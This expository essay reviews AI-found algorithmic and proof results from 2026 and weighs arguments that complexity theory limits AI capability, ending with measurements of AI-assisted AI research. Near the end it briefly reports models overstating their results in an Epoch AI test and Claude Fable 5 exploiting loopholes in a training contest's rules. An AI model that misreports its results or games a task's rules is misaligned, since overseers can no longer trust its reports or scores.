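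Suppose the algorithm is testing whether a line of weight 50 between A and B is necessary. A has a line of weight 20 to a portal P, and B has a line of weight 30 to a portal Q. The algorithm adds a line of weight 50 between P and Q in a much smaller network that contains only portals. If other lines of weight at most 50 connect P to Q there, then the route from A to B through P and Q uses no line heavier than 50, so the line between A and B is unnecessary. The algorithm can handle the network of portals in the same way, using an even smaller set of portals.

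The test fails if one of the lines to a portal is heavier than the line being tested. The algorithm spreads the lines over many rounds, and few tests would fail if it did this at random. In Zadeh's version, a counting argument shows that one fixed way of spreading the lines works whatever the results of the comparisons, and the algorithm finds it by exhaustive search, which requires no weight comparisons. An exact method then handles the few remaining lines.

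Aaronson quotes Khanna and colleagues as saying that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they themselves carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Dana Moshkovitz had earlier spent about two years on the same problem.

The constant factor fell quickly after that. Four days later, a preprint by L. Eriksson gave the first explicit bound, 944 comparisons per line. Zadeh, who used ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to develop the arguments, reduced it to 5.824 before the end of the month. For a network with a million dots and five million lines, the formulas that Zadeh collects give these upper bounds:

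| Method | Year | Comparisons per line |
|---|---|---|
| Borůvka | 1926 | 34 |
| Kruskal, with merge sort | 1956 | 21 |
| Prim, with a modern data structure | 2012 | 8.4 |
| Eriksson | November 2026 | 944 |
| Zadeh | November 2026 | 5.8 |

Eriksson's bound is lower than Kruskal's only for networks with more than about 2^945 lines. Zadeh's bound is already 30% below the bound for Prim's method on this network, but it counts only comparisons. The exhaustive searches between comparisons could take far longer than the time saved by making fewer comparisons, so this result does not yet give a faster program.

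### Removing coin tosses from programs with little memory

Another result from autumn 2026 shows that programs with little memory don't need coin tosses. OpenAI proved that L = BPL. L is the class of problems that a deterministic program can solve with memory proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. BPL is the class of problems that a program can solve with the same amount of memory if it can toss coins and is allowed a small chance of error.

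A program can test whether two dots in a network are connected, for example, by starting at one, moving between linked dots at random, and checking whether it reaches the other. With a million dots, it needs about 20 bits to store its position and 60 more to count its steps. Omer Reingold showed in 2004 how to solve this problem without random choices in a similar amount of memory. OpenAI's theorem extends this to every problem in BPL. The theorem limits only memory, so the program without random choices may take many more steps.

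OpenAI's release of 6 October included the L = BPL result, the proof of the unique games conjecture and the 9/4 matrix algorithm. Fortnow lists 40 families of results from the release in theoretical computer science, many of them faster algorithms. One solves Subset Sum in O(2^(0.49n)) steps; the worst-case exponent had been n/2 since 1974. If the constant factors were equal, the new algorithm would be twice as fast for 100 numbers, but both would need around 10^15 steps. The list also includes a polynomial-time method for a scheduling problem with three identical machines.

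### One success in ten attempts

OpenAI's release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted, or about 9%, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that the model settled special cases of another 27%. Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the problems attempted.

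Even 6% is a high rate for problems that experts had left open, and the results were cheap to produce. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the full cost per result is nearly 11 times that, or about $1,100 to $11,000.

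Success rates vary greatly with the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the October figure with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison's *1st August 2026* (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. But most of those problems ask for a better construction, so even a small improvement counts as success, whereas a proof has to be complete.

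The algorithms that AI systems found in autumn 2026 each answered a precise question that many people had already studied, so the literature contained most of the tools. The 3SUM algorithm combined published reductions with multiplication methods from around 1980, and the spanning tree result needed the optimal algorithm of 1999. Gasarch, on the Computational Complexity blog, agrees that AI is combining known ideas but does not see that as a problem. The code at the centre of the unique games proof is harder to describe as a combination of known ideas, since an expert on the conjecture found it alien. The model's successes also extend beyond obscure questions. According to Leech and colleagues, its apparent proofs cover 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-made ranking.

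OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot see how many failed attempts preceded most of them. The success rate also doesn't show whether the other 3,600 problems need new ideas or only a second attempt. A fairer test fixes the problems in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such a test, which uses open problems whose solutions a program can check. Each model gets four attempts at every problem, with up to a million tokens of output per attempt.

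### Why automatic checking matters so much

Even a low error rate becomes serious when hundreds of papers are released at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated one manuscript and two others that depended on it. By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

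Lean checks proofs as the evaluator checks AlphaEvolve's programs, but a proof that Lean accepts covers all input sizes. An accepted proof cannot contain a sign error, though people still have to check that the theorem is the one they intended. About 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs. According to a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's model found the arguments for the August results, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then produced the formal versions.

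Checking also makes a success rate of 6% useful, because the failed attempts use only computing time. Without a checker, experts would have to read about 17 attempts to find each solution. But people may not understand a proof even if it has been checked. Gasarch found most of the October papers hard to read, even for experts, and Fortnow asked Claude to write a clearer version of the unique games proof.

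### The human record

For most problems, human progress on algorithms has been slow or has stopped early. In 2021 Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to survey 113 families of algorithms, where each family consists of the methods for one problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all. About 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For very large inputs, 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as computer hardware.

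The day after the October release, Fortnow wrote that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. That is plausible if one counts settled questions, but the effect on running times is much smaller. By Sherry and Thompson's measure, which compares asymptotic running times at a given input size, the 9/4 algorithm is about five times faster than its predecessor for matrices with a million rows, and linear time for spanning trees saves at most a factor of four. In practice, constant factors outweigh both gains. AlphaEvolve's minor changes to Google's code have so far saved more computing time than any of the October algorithms.

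### Where there is room left

Better algorithms may still exist where there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds. For spanning trees, Zadeh also proved that some networks need more than 1.641 comparisons per line, so his upper bound is within a factor of about 3.5 of the best possible.

A network of six dots, with all 15 lines between them, illustrates the lower bound. The dots form two groups of three. The three lines within one group have the smallest weights, the three within the other have the next smallest, and the nine lines between the groups have the largest. The lightest tree connecting all six dots leaves out the heaviest line in each group and includes the lightest of the nine. Finding the heaviest line takes two comparisons in each group, and finding the lightest of the nine takes eight, for a total of 12. The dots can be grouped in ten ways, and the finished tree shows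 which grouping was used. An algorithm must therefore distinguish at least 10 × 2^12, or 40,960, cases. Fifteen comparisons can distinguish only 32,768, so it needs at least 16, which is more than one per line.

One of the October results shows that a T-step computation on a single-tape Turing machine needs only about T^(2/5) memory, improving on the earlier bound of about T^(1/2). Ignoring constant factors, a computation of 10^10 steps would need 10,000 squares of tape instead of 100,000, though saving memory this way can take far more time.

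Users will probably notice gains soonest from fitting programs to hardware, for instance by moving less data. The work on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, uses AlphaEvolve to adapt existing code to Google's AI chips. Lower bounds on the number of operations don't limit this kind of improvement, and an evaluator can measure it by timing the program. Every new chip also changes which program is fastest, so the search can be repeated for each one.

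## Do complexity limits cap how capable AI can become?

Hardness results rule out an AI that can solve every problem, but no theorem shows that they prevent AI from becoming much more capable than people. Some writers have concluded that they do, arguing that important tasks contain hard problems and that each further step on a hard problem takes far more computing, so extra intelligence soon stops being worthwhile. The best-known attempt to prove such a limit, the Ingenia theorem of 2024, does not cover the data that an AI system would actually learn from.

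### The argument and its defenders

The writer Ramez Naam used complexity to argue that AI would not suddenly improve itself far beyond human ability. Suppose the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. By Naam's reckoning, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself, because twice the effort buys only √2, or 1.41, times the intelligence. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, disagrees with Naam and sets out the wider argument roughly as follows:

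1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Such tasks are feasible only at small sizes, so the best agent can handle only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
4. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all four premises hold, even the most intelligent AI would change little.

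The LessWrong forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* supports the first premise with examples from daily life. Finding a time when a dozen busy people can meet, seating wedding guests and packing a suitcase under a weight limit are small cases of NP-hard problems. People put in some effort and settle for a decent answer. Language models also do better when they reason for longer, but the post points out that charts of this improvement show computing on a logarithmic scale. If each doubling of computing added two points to a test score, going from 60 to 80 would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much computing, and a user can afford only a limited number of doublings.

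Keith Adams, an investor who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research lab, makes a related argument against people who want to halt AI research in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). Adams argues that claims about superintelligence rely on a word with no technical definition, whereas hardness has a definition that applies to every solver. Adams expects naturally occurring hard problems to limit AI systems much as they limit people, and suggests using hard problems to build further barriers, as cryptographers do.

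Adams is right that a proof of hardness would apply to any AI, however capable. But few such proofs exist, and assumptions about hardness can be false. Six months after the essay appeared, AI systems found subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. P ≠ NP, the assumption Adams mainly relies on, has not been refuted. Even if true, it would not be enough to build a barrier, because a barrier, like encryption, needs problems that are hard on typical inputs.

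### What a million times more computing buys

Faster hardware only slightly increases the size of the problems that an exponential-time algorithm can solve. The table shows the largest 3-SAT formulas that can be solved in the worst case, ignoring constant factors, by trying every assignment and by the randomized algorithm that takes 1.307^n steps. It omits the subexponential algorithms of October 2026, which are faster only on formulas far larger than those in the table.

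| Steps available | Variables at 2^n | Variables at 1.307^n |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 59 | 154 |
| 10^24 | 79 | 206 |

A millionfold increase in computing power lets the first method handle 20 more variables and the second 52 more. Switching from the first method to the second on the old computer adds 95. Matching that by trying every assignment would take about 2 × 10^46 steps, 10^28 times as many as before. So an agent that finds a better algorithm can solve much larger instances than its rivals, even if the problem remains hard for everyone.

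The gain from better algorithms can also become very small. Lowering 1.307 to 1.300 would add only three variables to the formulas solvable in 10^18 steps. The second premise is therefore roughly true of agents that all use algorithms about as good as the best possible. Nobody knows how close today's algorithms are to the best possible. SAT solvers also handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, and the worst-case figures are of little use for predicting performance on those.

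Constant factors matter too. Gwern notes that careful programming and specialized chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude. If the running time grows like n³, a program 1,000 times faster can handle inputs ten times as large in the same time.

The same point weakens a popular argument from computability, that people can in principle compute anything a machine can. A person with enough paper could follow every step of an AI's reasoning, but at a millionth of the AI's speed, they would need 114 years to follow an hour of it.

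Many everyday examples are also too small for exponential growth to matter. According to the LessWrong post, it takes exponential time to find out whether a driver's route through eight errands can be improved. But eight stops allow only 40,320 orders, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. With 15 stops there are about 1.3 trillion orders, yet Bellman's method needs only about 7 million steps.

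### How often does a task need the exact answer?

Few people need a perfect solution to the large problems that remain. Gwern gives the example of a travelling salesman problem with 1,904,711 cities around the world. By 2007 researchers had found a tour at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest one. On a 10,000 km route, that would add less than 5 km.

The problem can often be changed as well. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that a language model can recognize a packing problem and call a specialized solver instead of solving it in words. People packing a suitcase leave something behind or buy a bigger suitcase instead of searching for the optimal arrangement. The post's author mostly agreed with Gwern's objections and described complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances".

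Some readers of Gwern's essay thought it dismissed useful evidence. Sorting takes about n log n steps, so one can safely guess that it is easy, and known methods for simulating quantum systems need exponential resources, which is a good reason to expect that task to be hard. The objection is fair when the result describes the version of the task that matters. The figure for sorting applies to nearly any list, but the NP-hardness of finding the shortest tour does not establish how hard it is for a delivery company to find a route within 1% of the shortest.

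Accepting an approximate answer does not always make a problem easier in the worst case. For example, finding even a very rough approximation to the largest clique in a network is NP-hard. For much of what people want from AI, such as diagnosing a patient or drafting a contract, nobody has defined the problem precisely enough to place it in a complexity class. For those tasks, the first premise is a guess about difficulty that no theorem supports.

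### What a small advantage is worth

In competitive settings, a small advantage can decide the outcome. Gwern compares the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo, rated about 3358, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. The time needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board, but that has not helped human players against computers on the ordinary board.

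Small differences in performance can likewise lead to large differences in profit. Suppose a shipping company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million. If better planning cut those costs by 1.5%, its profit would rise from $3 million to nearly $4.5 million. If it then lowered its prices, rivals with slightly worse planning might have to match them at a loss.

Animal brains provide a rougher comparison. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. Gwern thinks that extra neurons brought diminishing returns throughout this range, since a cat is hardly ten times as good as a mouse at most things. Yet people, unlike cats, have transformed the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure of ability, but the example shows that very large effects are possible even with diminishing returns.

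Small advantages are not always valuable. In noughts and crosses, any careful player can force a draw, so superhuman skill is no help against one. The third and fourth premises hold for some tasks but not others, and complexity theory does not distinguish between the two kinds of task.

### Chaos, Go and encryption

A complexity researcher posting as lazygraduatestudent discussed the essay with Gwern online. The researcher accepted the usual caveats about constants and worst cases but thought that some natural problems are out of reach. Predicting a chaotic system is one candidate. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten doublings, or 20 days. The researcher suspected that other people's reactions to an AI's political manoeuvres might be just as hard to predict.

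Gwern answered with a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. This works for a robot, which can correct its balance many times a second without predicting where it would fall. It works less well for the weather or a national election, which nobody has yet learned to control. The researcher's argument is stronger in those cases, though people face the same limits on prediction.

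The researcher's other main example was the game of Go. Even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy may be unable to work out who would win from a random position with perfect play. But an AI only has to play better than its opponents, who can't solve the position either. In any contest, a hard problem limits how well anyone can do, but it doesn't determine how much better one competitor can be than another.

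Encryption is different because its users choose the problem an attacker must solve. The researcher imagined two devices joined by a wire, each running only a text editor and RSA encryption. An AI could read the messages only by breaking RSA or getting physical access to a device. Gwern replied that attackers usually do go for the devices, for example by planting hardware or listening to keyboards. The researcher conceded this but pointed out that defenders then know what to protect. Limits of this kind are probably the most useful ones on an AI, although nobody has proved that RSA is secure.

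Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue more broadly in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AI with general human abilities is mathematically impossible, because no model can accurately predict complex systems such as people or the open-ended environments they act in. They also attribute part of AI's rising test scores to flawed tests and to answers that leaked into the training data. Leaked answers cannot explain a proof of a previously unproved conjecture, such as the unique games conjecture. Their main argument also seems to demand too much, because people act in the same environments without an accurate model of them. The lack of such a model therefore does not by itself prevent a machine from doing as well.

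### The Ingenia theorem

The arguments so far concern the tasks an AI would face. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) consider the task of creating the AI. They claim to prove that building a system with human-like cognition is intractable, even for an imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions for learning from examples of human behaviour.

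The rebuttal *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) reproduces the definitions. In the AI-by-Learning problem, a learner draws examples from a distribution, each consisting of a situation and a behaviour. It must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that picks a suitable behaviour at least slightly more often than random choice would. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten suit each situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 2% of the time beats it by one percentage point. The learner may fail to find such a program on most attempts, because its chance of success and the program's margin over random choice need only be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d, where n is the input size.

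This is a very low bar, so a proof that no efficient learner can clear it would be a strong result. The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the examples are strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and exactly one of two cases holds:

- Some efficient program below a given length predicts every label correctly.
- No program below that length predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss.

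The task is to decide which case holds. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara to argue that this problem is hard.

Suppose Ingenia had an efficient learner. We could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the program it produces on 10,000 new examples. Guessing by coin toss would get 5,000 right, give or take 50. If the program gets 6,000 right, the first case must hold. If many attempts never produce a program that clearly beats guessing, the second case almost certainly holds. An efficient learner would therefore solve a problem that most theorists believe has no efficient solution, so if they are right, no such learner exists.

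### Which distribution does the proof cover?

The reduction works only if the learner succeeds on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble human behaviour. Guerzhoy identifies this as the central flaw. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the formal proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. The proof would not apply to a learner that does well on human behaviour but fails on, say, the outputs of a cryptographic function.

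To show that the proof must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no system can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell images of below-average brightness from brighter ones, which needs little more than adding up the pixel values. The mistake resembles calling one particular formula hard because 3-SAT is NP-complete.

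The remaining theorem is correct, but its conclusion is weaker. Under standard assumptions, no efficient learner works for every distribution that an efficient program can sample from. Leslie Valiant's work on learning had already made this familiar in the 1980s, and it also follows from the existence of one-way functions.

Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij and colleagues consider it important that distributions are restricted to those an efficient program can sample from. This restriction excludes some impossible cases but still allows a great many that have nothing to do with people. It even allows examples in which people mostly produce ungrammatical nonsense.

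A better defence might be that people can carry out algorithms by hand, including cryptographic functions, so human behaviour includes examples that no learner could predict. Guerzhoy answers that people do this slowly and write down intermediate steps, and that learning would be much easier if the training data included those steps. The data might also contain code for the algorithm. If the person uses a secret key that the data leave out, the learner will fail, but this isn't a limit specific to machines, because any other person who tried to imitate the output without the key would fail too.

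The dispute continues. In a 2026 paper listed by Radboud University, van Rooij and Guest again present the theorem as showing that AI systems cannot scale to human-level cognition. Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared the same year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof. The rebuttal doesn't prove that human abilities can be learned from data. Someone could still prove that they can't, but the proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to account for learners whose design suits that behaviour, an advantage that the no-free-lunch theorem allows.

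Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues from evolution that if no feasible physical process can produce beings with human-level language, then humans are the result of an astronomically unlikely accident. Guerzhoy considers it easier to believe that the problem is tractable. But evolution produced one kind of mind, using a whole planet's resources over billions of years, and a single success does not show how the required resources grow with the size of the problem. Likewise, an asymptotic lower bound would not show that a mind of human size takes too many resources to build.

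### When AI designs AI

No one has proved a lower bound on the computation needed to train a capable model. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three neurons can fit a given set of examples exactly. Engineers still train networks with billions of weights because they need low error on real data, not a perfect fit to arbitrary examples.

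The limit on matrix multiplication is more relevant, since training consists largely of multiplying matrices. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the schoolbook method uses about 69 billion multiplications, while the lower bound in OpenAI's preprint is about 67 million. Even if practical methods reached that bound, it would limit only the number of multiplications in each exact product. It would not determine how many products a model needs to learn something, and a better design might need fewer or smaller products.

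Without such a bound, arguments about self-improvement depend on assumptions. In a second post, Naam discussed a reader's spreadsheet in which a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, and each new mind then designs the next. The results depend on how the difficulty of creating a mind grows with its intelligence, x. If each designer works for the same length of time, with effort proportional to its intelligence, the first few generations are as follows:

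| Difficulty grows like | Intelligence of successive minds | Limit | Limit with twice the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 2, 8, 128, 32,768 | none | none |
| x | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none | none |
| x² | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 | 8 |
| 2^x | 2, 3, 3.58, 3.84 | 4 | 5.44 |

Naam was right that improvement levels off when difficulty grows like x², but the second mind in the sequence is more intelligent than the first, not 70% as intelligent. The limit is still four times the starting level, and doubling the computing power doubles that limit.

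Gwern objects that an AI would not design its successor from scratch, because it can copy itself with almost no effort. If each generation has to do only the work of improving on the last, the x² sequence becomes 2, 3.46, 5.08, 6.80 and keeps growing, with steps that approach 2. Gwern also points out that a process with a limit can still matter enormously if the limit is far above human ability.

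These models can't predict what will happen, since nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence or knows which row of the table is closest to reality. Complexity theory doesn't rule out slow improvement or make it likely. lazygraduatestudent suggested that if people took 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as a person, that AI might need another 100 years to make its own design twice as good, even with far more computing power.

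### What tests of AI research have found

Evidence on AI improving AI therefore has to come from measurement. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. The human method, called self-distillation policy optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models also overstated their results.

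This result suggests that AI could not yet do such research alone, but it is not evidence of a complexity limit. People had already found the method with feasible resources, so the problem was not intractable. The models lacked something the researchers had, such as judgment about which experiments to run. The test covered only one invention.

Models do better when the goal is narrow and easy to measure. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single graphics processor. Claude Fable 5 did best both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

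AI can speed up a company's research without doing all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this effect. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

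The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's best estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

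Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

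If hard problems were about to cap progress, more research effort would probably bring smaller gains. METR found the opposite, at least for the past year and for tasks with clear answers. METR's estimate does not establish how long this will last, because improvement can speed up for years and still level off later. Progress on benchmarks also may not carry over to work that is harder to score. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.
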